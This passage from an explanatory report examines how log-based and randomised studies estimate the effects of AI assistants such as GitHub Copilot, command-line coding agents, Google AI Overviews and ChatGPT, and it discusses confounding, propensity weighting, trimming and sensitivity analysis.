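Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that edit code alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, which the researchers attribute to work that people still do themselves, such as reviewing code. A company that measured commits would therefore judge the tools very differently from one that measured releases.

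### Microsoft's advice to customers

Microsoft's *Causal Inference* is a guide for companies estimating the effect of Microsoft 365 Copilot from their own records. Its main example estimates the effect on the hours staff spend in meetings, emails and other work with people outside the organisation. The treatment is how much each person uses Copilot, such as their number of active days, because light and heavy use may have different effects. The covariates include job level, tenure, region, Copilot training and working patterns such as the size of a person's network. The company exports data from one month before it assigned licences and three months after.

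The guide recommends difference-in-differences, interrupted time-series analysis and causal forests. Interrupted time-series analysis fits a line to the period before Copilot and tests for a jump or change of slope afterwards. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without Copilot and that nothing else important happened at the same time. A causal forest combines double machine learning with decision trees to find groups of staff who benefit more than others. It requires unconfoundedness and overlap.

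Much of the guide's advice is sound, including measuring confounders no later than the start of use, checking that the groups were similar beforehand, correcting for testing many subgroups and comparing the results with user interviews. But one month contains only about four weekly observations, too few to establish a trend. The guide treats a p-value above 0.05 as a good result on its test for parallel trends, but with so little data the test would often miss a real divergence. The Facebook link study, by comparison, used six months of closely related behaviour.

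The guide also argues that agreement between the methods should increase confidence, because their assumptions differ. This is true only for biases that affect some methods and not others. Suppose a sales team wins a large client, and the extra meetings increase both its use of Copilot to prepare and its time with outsiders. All three methods could show the same false effect of Copilot.

Analysts should also distinguish the effect of having access to an assistant from the effect of using it. The guide's stated aim is to estimate how much more productive people would become if the company gave them access to Copilot, but its example measures the effect of using it. In the randomised Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, the two estimates for email time differed almost threefold.

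### Adopters compared with their predicted trend

Microsoft's researchers had a much longer record to work with when the company's engineers began using two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Engineers give these agents typed instructions in a text window. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January, and compared their output with a prediction of what it would have been without the agents.

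To make the prediction, the researchers took a sample of engineers who never used either agent and divided them at random into ten groups. They calculated how many pull requests each group merged per engineer per day, and modelled how the adopters' output had moved with these ten series over the previous 461 days. They then used the ten series from 5 January to 29 April to predict the adopters' output over the same period. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

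This method allows for differences between adopters and non-adopters, such as adopters having been more productive all along, provided that the relationship between the two groups' output would have stayed the same without adoption. The prediction accounts for holidays and company-wide events, which affect both groups, but not for anything that affected only the adopters after 5 January. For example, Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that many adopters might have been working on a product that shipped in those months.

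They looked for such problems with a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the rollout had begun on 6 October 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval of −10.6% to 8.6%. The model therefore predicted the adopters' output fairly well in the autumn, although an error of several per cent is still possible. But the test can't rule out that the engineers who tried the agents were those whose projects became busy in January, because their output would have looked normal in October.

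The choice of comparison engineers could add to this bias. Engineers whose workload grew in February or March had more reason to try an agent, and anyone who did dropped out of the comparison group, so those who remained may have had an unusually quiet spring. All the engineers could use Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the estimated gain from adding a command-line agent, not the gain over working without AI.

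Murphy-Hill and colleagues modelled which engineers without access to Claude Code would try Copilot CLI for the first time in a given week. This works like a propensity model updated weekly. They separately modelled which of those engineers kept using it, defined as using it on at least five of the first 14 days.

| Characteristic of the engineer | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of continuing |
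|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it | +216% | +66% |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | −12% to −15% |
| Direct manager had recently used it | +82% | +22% |
| Created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

Each row compares engineers who had the characteristic with engineers who had none of it, such as those with no colleagues using the tool. Odds are the chance of trying the tool divided by the chance of not trying it. If 2% of engineers without such colleagues tried Copilot CLI in a given week, 216% higher odds would mean that about 6% of the engineers compared with them did.

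Colleagues' use predicted adoption far better than past coding activity did, so a propensity model that included only an engineer's own behaviour would miss the strongest recorded predictor. Whether leaving it out would bias an estimate depends on why teams adopt together. If someone happened to show the tool to their colleagues, the timing of adoption was close to random, which allows a useful comparison. If the team had just begun a large coding project, that project could have raised both adoption and output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cannot separate colleagues' influence from the tendency of similar engineers to work together, and any such influence would also be a spillover.

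Engineers who had often used Copilot in a code editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it. A propensity model for people who try an assistant may therefore not work for regular users.

### The same engineer in different weeks

Heilman and colleagues avoided comparing users with non-users at all. They followed 16,223 Microsoft software engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks of light use or none. They measured use by counting prompts, suggestions and accepted suggestions. Their model was:

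log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + a × coding hours + b × browser hours + usage level

The engineer term is constant for each person, so it accounts for lasting differences in skill, role and enthusiasm for AI. The week term accounts for anything that affects everyone at once, such as a holiday. The usage-level term is zero in weeks without Copilot, so its value in other weeks is the estimated effect.

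Engineers completed 21.0% more pull requests in weeks with 1 to 41 Copilot interactions than in their weeks without Copilot. The difference was 39.4% in weeks with 42 to 164 interactions and 40.5% in weeks with 165 or more. These estimates control for coding and browser time.

Comparing each engineer's weeks with and without Copilot avoids bias from the best engineers using it most. This is a major advantage over matching, which removes only the differences that the logs record. However, a person's weeks can differ for reasons unrelated to Copilot. The method also can't measure lasting benefits well. If an engineer learns a technique from Copilot in March and still uses the technique in April, output rises in the weeks without Copilot too, and the estimated effect shrinks.

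### Whether to hold coding time constant

The case for including coding time in the model is that engineers both use Copilot more and produce more in busy weeks. Before a deadline, an engineer might write code for 30 hours instead of 15. They would probably use Copilot more and finish more pull requests, even if Copilot had no effect on output. Comparing weeks with the same number of coding hours removes this source of bias.

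The argument against holding coding time constant is that Copilot may itself change how long people spend coding. Suppose an engineer has four pull requests to complete in a week, which take 24 hours without Copilot and 20 hours with it, and spends the extra four hours in meetings. Copilot has not changed the number of pull requests completed that week. But holding coding time constant gives an increase of 20%, because the engineer would have finished only 3.3 pull requests in 20 hours without Copilot.

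Heilman and colleagues recognise that their model measures this kind of efficiency rather than the total effect on output. They argue that the total effect should be at least as large, as long as engineers don't systematically spend the time they save on work that produces no pull requests. That condition may well fail, since in the randomised Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, time saved on email brought no detectable increase in finished documents.

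Holding coding time constant can also create a bias. If Copilot saves time, a week that took 20 hours of coding with Copilot probably involved more work to begin with than a week that took 20 hours without it. An analyst comparing the two weeks would wrongly attribute the extra work to Copilot. Analysts usually avoid this by using covariates measured before the treatment, but a covariate from the previous week wouldn't reflect this week's deadline. A company with only logs has to judge whether adjusting for current coding time or relying on earlier covariates would produce the smaller error.

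Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not adjust for coding time in their within-person analysis of the command-line agents. They found that engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used one on at least five days. Part of this pattern could reflect time spent coding, because an engineer who codes every day has more chances both to use an agent and to finish work. The researchers also suspect that the weeks of heavier use may have involved easier tasks, and they call the result an association.

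Estimates also depend on how researchers measure use. When Heilman and colleagues counted days of Copilot use instead of interactions, their estimate for the highest level of use rose from 40.5% to 54%, even with coding time held constant.

### What the placebo tests can rule out

Heilman and colleagues ran seven tests of other explanations for their result. In one, they analysed engineers' use of Copilot in Word, Excel and other office programs instead of their use of GitHub Copilot. Office use should have little effect on code, but if engineers simply used more AI in their productive weeks, it should also have predicted more pull requests. The estimates stayed close to zero. In another test, they checked whether an engineer's Copilot use predicted teammates' output. The estimates were only 1% to 2%, which is evidence against the explanation that shared deadlines raised both Copilot use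 and output.

The increase was greatest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, at 70% in weeks of heavy use, which suggests that engineers were not merely splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out pull requests that changed only documentation or settings. Copilot use in one week did not predict output in the next, so a productive spell lasting several weeks is an unlikely explanation.

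None of these tests rules out a change in tasks from one week to the next. Suppose an engineer builds a clearly specified feature one week and hunts for an obscure bug the next. The feature suits Copilot but would have produced several pull requests without it, while the bug might produce one small change after the same number of coding hours. Copilot use in Word and teammates' output could stay the same in both weeks. New features may also touch more files, so a change in tasks could explain the large effect on big pull requests too.

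Heilman and colleagues found that engineers also reviewed more of their teammates' code in weeks when they used Copilot more. The researchers take this as evidence that engineers weren't writing more code simply because they were doing fewer reviews. But engineers would also do more of both in weeks when they were unusually motivated or were interrupted less, whether or not Copilot helped. The researchers list bursts of motivation and easier tasks among the explanations they cannot rule out, and say that only a randomised experiment could settle the question.

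They describe their evidence as an association and say that a causal reading depends on an assumption they cannot test. Murphy-Hill and colleagues are less consistent. They call their within-person result an association, but also say that adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they "would have otherwise". That is a causal claim, and it could also be biased because engineers chose whether to adopt the agents.

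Everyone who worked on the Security Copilot, GitHub Copilot and command-line agent studies was a Microsoft employee. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells all of these assistants except Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure, but that their position may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation.

One of their results also favours their employer's product. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may better suit how Microsoft works. Other researchers would need Microsoft's internal logs to investigate further, whereas the Replika and Cursor studies, both by university researchers, use public posts and code.

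## Assistants studied both ways

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that compares an estimate from adjusted logs with a randomised holdout for the same AI assistant and the same users. Companies may have made such comparisons privately. The closest published design is the one Young and Dillon used for a Windows feature, but Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature does. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines a small experiment with records of which language model people chose, but it tests the method on partly simulated data and stored model outputs.

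In the Alibaba trial, Ni and colleagues had the necessary data: four weeks of each agent's earlier performance, a record of whether the agent used a suggestion in each chat, and a random control group. An analyst could set the control group aside, estimate the effect of use from the other agents' records, and compare that estimate with the randomised result. Until someone publishes such a test, the closest evidence comes from studies with only some of these data.

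### AI summaries in Google Search

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on some search results pages. Google decides which searches get one, so people don't choose to open it as they would an assistant.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a Chrome extension to measure the effect of Google's AI summaries on clicks in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and followed each for two weeks. For 396 people, the extension only recorded their searches. For another 374, it also hid the summaries. It sent the rest to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

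The extension ran in the browser, after Google had sent its usual page. If the page contained a summary, the extension removed it and moved the other results up. The researchers therefore knew which searches had triggered a summary in both groups (43% of searches in the group that could see summaries and 41% in the group that couldn't), and could compare clicks on just those searches. Over 95% of people in each group noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, and the two groups made about the same number of searches.

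On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they could see the summary and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so the summaries cut these clicks by 38%. On searches without a summary, the groups did not differ detectably. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a revised estimate of 39.8%. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that the researchers swapped the two groups after two weeks and got consistent results from the roughly 60% of people who had kept the extension.

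Agarwal and Sen don't present an observational estimate, but readers can calculate one from their published averages. The estimate compares searches that triggered a summary with searches that didn't, using only the people who saw Google as usual.

| Outcome per search | Summary shown | No summary triggered | Summary triggered but hidden | Naive estimate | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
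| Clicks to outside websites | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.61 | −40% | −38% |
| Chance of no such click | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.54 | +44% | +33% |
| Clicks on advertisements | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | About −60% | No detectable change |

The naive estimate is almost exactly right for clicks to outside websites but badly wrong for clicks on advertisements, even though both estimates come from the same people and the same searches. People rarely clicked on advertisements after such searches even when the extension hid the summary, probably because they wanted information rather than something to buy. Without the experiment, an analyst would have wrongly concluded that summaries reduced Google's advertising clicks on those searches by more than half.

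The success with outside clicks was therefore partly luck. When the summary is hidden, searches that would trigger one happen to lead to about as many outside clicks as other searches. Summaries further down the page had no detectable effect in the experiment, but comparing the 0.68 clicks on those searches with the 0.63 on searches without a summary would suggest that they increase clicks by 8%.

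These results don't test propensity scores, because the naive estimate is unadjusted. They do show that the size of the bias can differ greatly between outcomes for a single AI product, as it did for Young and Dillon's Windows feature.

### Pew's browsing data

Most people know the observational version of this result from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, so they clicked 47% less often when a summary appeared.

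Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted the same data for differences between people and for three features of the search: its length, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The gap remained, but its size depended on the search:

change in log-odds of a click = −0.68 + 0.12 (if a question) + 0.12 (if it has a noun and a verb) + 0.02 × number of words

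For a two-word search with neither feature, this comes to −0.64, so the odds of a click were about half as high with a summary. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds were only about a fifth lower. Summaries appeared on 53% of searches with ten or more words but 8% of those with one or two, so the association was weakest for the searches that most often had them. The adjustment also doesn't account for what the person wanted. Someone who types a shop's name to reach its website will nearly always click, while someone who wants to know a film star's age may not need to. Chapekis and colleagues say they can't make causal claims from these data.

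The two studies measured different behaviour, so the experiment's 38% does not confirm Pew's 47%. Pew checked whether the next page a person visited was one of the links on the first page of results. Agarwal and Sen counted every click to an outside website, including clicks on links inside the summary. When there was no summary, Pew recorded a click on 15% of visits, whereas people in the experiment clicked through on half of their searches. With such different starting points, the similar percentage falls could easily be a coincidence.

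Pew also didn't observe whether people saw a summary. Its researchers repeated the March searches in April and recorded whether a summary appeared then. They may have counted some people as seeing a summary who hadn't, and missed others who had, which would tend to shrink the measured gap. Summaries had also spread from 18% of searches in Pew's data to about 42% by the time of the experiment, so they probably covered different kinds of search. Pew's panel was designed to represent American adults, while the experiment recruited active desktop users from Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

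Other observational estimates vary so much that at least one was likely to be close to the experimental result. The marketing trade outlet PPC Land lists reductions of 34.5% and 58% from two analyses by the software company Ahrefs, and 61% from the marketing agency Seer Interactive. Seer's figure is the fall in click-through rate between June 2024 and September 2025. The rate for searches without a summary fell by 41% over the same period, so something else was also reducing clicks. If searches with summaries would otherwise have followed the same trend, their rate would have fallen to 59% of its earlier level. It fell to 39%, which is about 34% lower. This simple adjustment nearly halves the estimate, moving it from well above the experimental figure to slightly below it.

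### Optional AI feedback for trainee tutors

In a smaller trial, people could choose whether to use the AI, as they can with most assistants. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students taking online lessons in how to tutor. In each lesson, the researchers randomly chose which students could ask GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for feedback on a written answer, then compared scores on a test at the end.

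Students who got the feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than everyone else, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. But being offered the feedback changed scores by −0.08, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.01. In the published table, students received feedback in 568 of the 1,671 lessons where it was offered, about a third, but the text gives the proportion as two-thirds. Dividing the effect of the offer by a take-up of one-third gives an effect of about −0.24 for using the feedback, and dividing by two-thirds gives −0.12. Whichever take-up figure is right, the randomised comparison suggests that the feedback didn't help, contrary to the comparison of users with non-users.

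This looks like the comparison missing from the literature, but the randomised half isn't reliable enough to treat as the true answer. For some lessons, the researchers offered feedback to everybody for a period, so those students had no control group from the same dates. This may have distorted the results for a lesson on reacting to pupils' errors, which 574 students took with the offer and only 94 without it. Students who used the feedback averaged 64%, those who had the offer but didn't get feedback averaged 56%, and the control group averaged 73%. If the groups were comparable, using the feedback must have lowered students' scores by about 44 percentage points. It is much more likely that different kinds of students took the lesson at different times.

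Another problem is that feedback may have changed the covariates in the propensity model. Thomas and colleagues used behaviour such as the number of attempts and the time spent on the training to predict how often each student would ask for feedback, but students who received feedback could try the question again. The researchers have released their data, so someone could repeat the analysis, restricting it to properly randomised periods and using only covariates from earlier lessons. With so few students, though, the result would probably be too imprecise to settle much.

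### ChatGPT use and loneliness

Even in a well-run trial, only comparisons between the groups as originally assigned are randomised. Agarwal and Sen treat their AI Mode results as exploratory because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, so those who remained were no longer a random sample.

The best-known research on ChatGPT and well-being, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combines an analysis of the platform with a trial. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published it in March 2025. For the platform analysis, the researchers used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. For the trial, they followed 981 people for 28 days.

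The trial randomly assigned people to use text or voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or any they liked. It can therefore show whether voice affects people differently from text, but not how ChatGPT affects loneliness overall, because every group used it. People were asked to use it for a few minutes each day, but how much they used it was not randomised.

At the end of the trial, people who had used ChatGPT more reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so this comparison isn't randomised, although news readers could easily assume it is. As with Replika, an event such as a break-up could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to the chatbot, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't remove this bias.

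The platform analysis also linked very heavy use to signs of dependence. This agrees with the trial's result, but the trial doesn't validate the logs here. People chose how much to use ChatGPT in both studies, so the same unrecorded events could produce both results.

The random assignment to voice can be used to estimate the effect of time spent talking only if voice affects loneliness solely by changing how long people talk. If that were true and voice led people to talk for longer, dividing the difference in loneliness by the difference in minutes would estimate the effect of a minute's use. But this assumption, called the exclusion restriction, could easily fail because hearing a friendly voice might affect loneliness directly. A more convincing trial would randomise the amount of use itself, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

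### Randomised and log-based Copilot figures

For coding assistants, both kinds of estimate exist for similar products and the same broad outcome, the number of pull requests a developer completes.

| | Randomised trials of GitHub Copilot | Logs of GitHub Copilot | Logs of command-line agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
| People | Developers at three companies | Microsoft engineers | Microsoft engineers who adopted an agent |
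| Tool | Suggestions while typing | Copilot in code editors | Claude Code and Copilot CLI |
| Compared with | Developers not yet offered Copilot | The same engineer's weeks without Copilot | Predicted output without the agents |
| Increase in pull requests | 26% (6% to 46%) | 40.5% in weeks of heaviest use | 24% (14.5% to 33.7%) |

The 2025 log estimate is about 14 percentage points higher than the randomised estimate, and the 2026 log estimate is within two points of it. Neither difference measures bias in the logs, because the true effects were probably different.

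The tools developed from autocomplete to agents in those years. The baseline also changed, because the engineers in the 2026 study already had Copilot in their editors, while the trials' control groups had not yet been offered it.

The amount of use also differs. Heilman and colleagues report 40.5% for weeks with at least 165 interactions. Their estimates average about 34% over all weeks in which engineers used Copilot, which reduces the supposed bias from 14 points to 8 with the same data and method. Heilman and colleagues also hold coding time constant, while the trials let it vary, so the two methods could give different answers even if neither is biased.

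The studies also covered different people. The trials' estimate applies to developers who used Copilot because their employer offered it, while the engineers in the 2026 study had chosen to try a new kind of tool within weeks of its arrival.

The trials' confidence interval contains both log-based estimates, so sampling error alone could hide or create a gap of this size. Results also vary in the wider literature. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that randomised field experiments range from no significant change in pull requests to a significant increase, and that studies using subscription or usage records report increases from a few per cent to over 60%. Comparing one figure from each group can therefore make log-based estimates look accurate or very inaccurate, depending on which figures are chosen.

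Microsoft's 2022 trial could support a much fairer test. It recorded which invited developers used Copilot and how many pull requests each completed. An analyst could apply Heilman and colleagues' week-by-week method to those developers and compare the result with the randomised estimate for the same people, tool and months. Both estimates would still have to describe the same amount of use. The randomised estimate had a standard error of 12.9 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large bias.

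## Why people who use an assistant differ in ways the logs miss

An estimate from adjusted logs is right only if people with the same recorded past would have behaved the same way without the assistant. There are several reasons to doubt this for AI assistants, and they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

### The need of the moment

People often open an assistant because of something that happened that day. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. On computers, work was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming questions rose on weekdays, philosophical ones rose late at night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah) found that emotions and wellbeing made up 3.4% of health questions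 in the daytime and 5.2% at night. Neither study followed individuals, so different people may have been online at different hours. But the pattern is also what we would expect if people's needs change within a day.

A need like this can also change the outcome. Suppose two colleagues each wrote five reports last month. On Monday a client asks one of them for three extra reports by Friday, and she opens the assistant and writes them. The other has an ordinary week. Their histories match, so the adjusted estimate of the assistant's effect includes the three extra reports, even though the client's request produced them.

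A deadline makes the assistant look more useful than it is, because it leads people to both use the assistant and write more. Illness can make the assistant look less useful, because someone who asks it about symptoms at night and then takes two days off will write less that week. Loneliness can make a companion chatbot such as Replika look more harmful than it is, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to use one.

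There is some evidence that loneliness comes before social use of chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. People who felt less socially connected at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that major life events such as break-ups did not predict more use. This counts against the idea that such events explain most social use of chatbots. But the surveys were four months apart, so they could easily have missed someone who talked to a chatbot for two weeks after a break-up and then stopped.

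To reduce this bias, a company needs records from the hours or days before each use, such as newly assigned tasks, calendar deadlines and sick leave. It needs the same records for non-users over the same period. Weekly data can be too coarse. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tracked Microsoft engineers week by week, but say their model of adoption would not account for a personal project or holiday that changed whether someone tried the agent that week.

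### Expecting the assistant to help

People also choose which work to give an assistant. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could use AI on each of four tasks; 17.5% used it every time and 20.7% never did. Among the rest, more favoured AI for the difficult versions of the tasks than for the easy ones. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) likewise found that software developers used AI more for tasks they considered valuable or demanding.

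When people choose the assistant for work where it helps most, the expected gain usually depends on how that work would have gone without it. This dependence biases estimates of the ATT, the average effect on those who chose to use the assistant. Choosing by gain alone would leave the ATT unbiased, but the estimate would be too high for everyone else. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer in METR's first trial reports holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks that would have taken longest.

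Suppose a developer has two bugs that look the same in the logs. One would take two hours without AI and the other would take ten. The developer fixes the easy one alone in two hours and the hard one with the assistant in six. The assistant saved four hours on the hard bug, but comparing the times for the two bugs suggests that it added four.

The bias reverses if people save the assistant for clearly specified jobs they would have finished quickly anyway, so an analyst can't predict its direction without knowing how people choose which jobs to give the assistant. People can also misjudge where AI helps. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants overestimated AI's benefits on simple tasks, so the heaviest users don't necessarily gain the most.

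The most useful addition to the logs would be an estimate of how long each task should take without AI, made before anyone decides whether to use it. Many software teams already estimate the size of each job when planning. These estimates are far less than the complete model of users' preferences required under the Catch-22 argument about Twitter.

### People and tasks with no history

Matching people on past behaviour doesn't work for those who have no history, such as new employees. Their output usually rises over the first few months as they learn the job. At Microsoft, engineers in their first year had 11% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those with 5 to 15 years there. If an analyst matched a new engineer who used the tool to an established non-user with the same low output, the new engineer's normal improvement would look like an effect of the tool.

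Murphy-Hill and colleagues tried to avoid this when they compared engineers by length of service. They left out anyone who had been at Microsoft for less than six months when they first used an agent. The estimated gain was still unusually large for engineers in their first year, and the researchers warn that some of these engineers may still have been settling in.

Leaving new people out also changes whose behaviour a study measures. To estimate the agents' effect, Murphy-Hill and colleagues kept only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. The results therefore don't cover people who joined later or those who rarely wrote code until they had an agent, and a company might care most about these groups.

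Established users can also have no history of a relevant task, because assistants lead people to try new things. One engineer in a Microsoft survey described making larger changes "that I never would have taken on in the past". *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the range of topics people discussed with ChatGPT widened steadily over time. Nearly everyone's past count for a new task is zero, so adjusting for past counts removes little bias, as Eckles and Bakshy found for rarely shared websites on Facebook.

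Some of the missing information may exist outside the logs. Staff records show when someone joined and what they did before, and a consumer product could ask new users a few questions at sign-up. The logs should also distinguish someone who wrote nothing last month from someone who did not yet have an account, since both can appear as zero. Comparing new users only with non-users who joined in the same month would remove much of the bias from settling in, but not the bias from keener newcomers choosing the assistant.

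### When past behaviour already includes the assistant

Once someone has used an assistant for months, their recent history is partly an effect of it, so adjusting for that history can remove the effect the analyst wants to measure. Suppose a worker wrote four documents a week before getting an assistant and has written six a week since. A year later, an analyst uses last month's output as the covariate and matches this worker with a non-user who writes six documents a week unaided. Both write six a week the following month, so the estimated effect is zero when the true effect is two documents a week.

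The analyst can also overestimate the effect. Suppose another worker's output falls from four documents a week to three while they learn to use the assistant, and then rises to five. An analyst who takes the covariate from the learning period will match this worker with someone who normally writes three, and will estimate an effect of two documents a week when the true effect is one.

Office and coding assistants are especially prone to this problem because so many people already use them. For example, the engineers in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study could already use GitHub Copilot in their code editors throughout the 461-day baseline.

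Companies can reduce the problem by saving a copy of each person's records from before they first used the assistant. But those records go out of date. A worker who adopted an assistant in 2023 may since have been promoted, and their output from 2022 is weak evidence of what they would write now without AI. A company's logs also don't normally show when someone began using a rival's assistant, so even the oldest records may include work done with AI.

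The analyst could instead ask a narrower question, such as how people who stop using the assistant differ afterwards from similar people who continue. Both groups have already used the assistant, so the analyst can validly adjust for their recent behaviour. But this comparison estimates the effect of continuing for another month or two, and people often stop for reasons that affect their output, such as changing jobs.

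### When almost everyone uses the assistant

Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people used generative AI in 2026. Many people still did not, but there may be few non-users in the group a company wants to study. In the experiment behind *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), 89 of the 92 participants who could use an AI assistant while searching for information online did so at least once, which left only three non-users for comparison. Non-users are easier to find in studies of social use. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, only 26% to 30% of people reported using chatbots socially at any one time.

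People who still don't use an assistant may be unusual. *AI Where It Matters* found that experienced developers used AI somewhat less. Comparing users with non-users makes the assistant look less useful if the non-users are mostly experts who work quickly without help, and more useful if they are mostly people with little work to do.

Weighting magnifies whatever is peculiar about these people, because each non-user's weight, e/(1 − e), rises steeply as the propensity score e approaches 1:

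| Propensity score | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 ÷ 0.01 | 99 |

Small errors in the score also matter more when the score is near 1. If the model gives someone a score of 0.98 instead of 0.99, the weight falls from 99 to 49. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that estimated scores can be very close to 0 or 1 even when the true ones aren't, which makes weighted estimates unstable.

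Large weights also make the estimate less precise. Suppose that of 100 non-users, 99 have a weight of 9 and one has a weight of 99. That one person has a tenth of the total weight in the comparison group's average. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², gives 55, so the average is about as precise as one from 55 equally weighted people.

Adding covariates can make it harder to find comparable users and non-users. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that analysts collect more covariates to make unconfoundedness more plausible, but each one can also make it easier to predict who uses the treatment. If 20 unrelated characteristics each raise the odds of using an assistant by 20%, someone with all of them has 38 times the odds of someone with none (1.2²⁰). An analyst who could record every deadline, task and mood might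 remove most of the confounding, but then hardly any users would have a comparable non-user.

### Trimming changes whose effect is estimated

The usual remedy is trimming, or dropping people with extreme propensity scores, as Netflix's analysts do. The estimate becomes more stable, but it describes different people. In this made-up example, nearly all daily writers use the assistant:

| | Users | Non-users | Propensity score | True effect, documents a week |
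|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily writers | 4,950 | 50 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Occasional writers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average effect on all users is 2.6 documents a week. If the analyst drops everyone with a score above 0.9, only the occasional writers remain and the average effect is 0.5. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out 83% of the people who use the assistant, so a company that reported it as "the effect on our users" would understate that effect by a factor of about five.

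Milli and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis and capped the largest weights, but the weighted groups may then no longer match. In this example, capping the weights at 9 would make the 50 daily writers without the assistant count as 450 people instead of 4,950. Daily writers would make up 31% of the weighted comparison group but 83% of the users. If they write more than occasional writers, the estimate would count that difference as an effect of the assistant.

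An analyst who trims should therefore report how many users were dropped and describe them. A company can't use trimmed logs to estimate the effect on its heaviest users. It might find suitable non-users in records from earlier in the rollout, when some heavy writers were still waiting for access for reasons unrelated to their work. If everyone got access at once, it would need a holdout.

### Why good balance is not enough

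Propensity-score methods are designed to balance the recorded covariates, so good balance shows only that the adjustment worked on those covariates. Analysts often present it as evidence that users and non-users are comparable, but an unrecorded cause is balanced only as far as the recorded covariates predict it. Users and non-users could have the same average age, mix of jobs and average output last month, while 40% of the users and 15% of the non-users have a deadline this week.

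Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) also argue, in *Making sense of sensitivity*, that passing a placebo test may be consistent with no hidden confounding but cannot prove that there is none. They recommend adding a sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

In a simple version, the bias is the hidden cause's impact on the outcome multiplied by its imbalance between the groups:

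bias = difference in outcome between people with and without the hidden cause × difference in how common it is among users and non-users

Both differences are between people with the same propensity score. In the earlier example of 10,000 staff, the adjusted logs gave an effect of 1.75 documents a week. Suppose people with a deadline write three more documents a week than similar people without one. If 40% of users and 15% of comparable non-users have a deadline, the bias is

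3 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.75 documents a week

Subtracting this 0.75 from 1.75 leaves 1.0, which is what the holdout found. To reduce the estimate to zero, deadlines would have to be 58 percentage points more common among users (1.75 ÷ 3). But the assistant had to add 1.5 documents a week to justify its price, and a difference of just over 8 points would bring the estimate below that threshold. A result can therefore be robust evidence that the assistant has some effect without showing reliably that it is worth buying.

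This calculation requires the analyst to name a hidden cause and put numbers on it. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value avoids that. It is the share of the remaining variation in both use and the outcome that hidden causes would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = t ÷ √(degrees of freedom)

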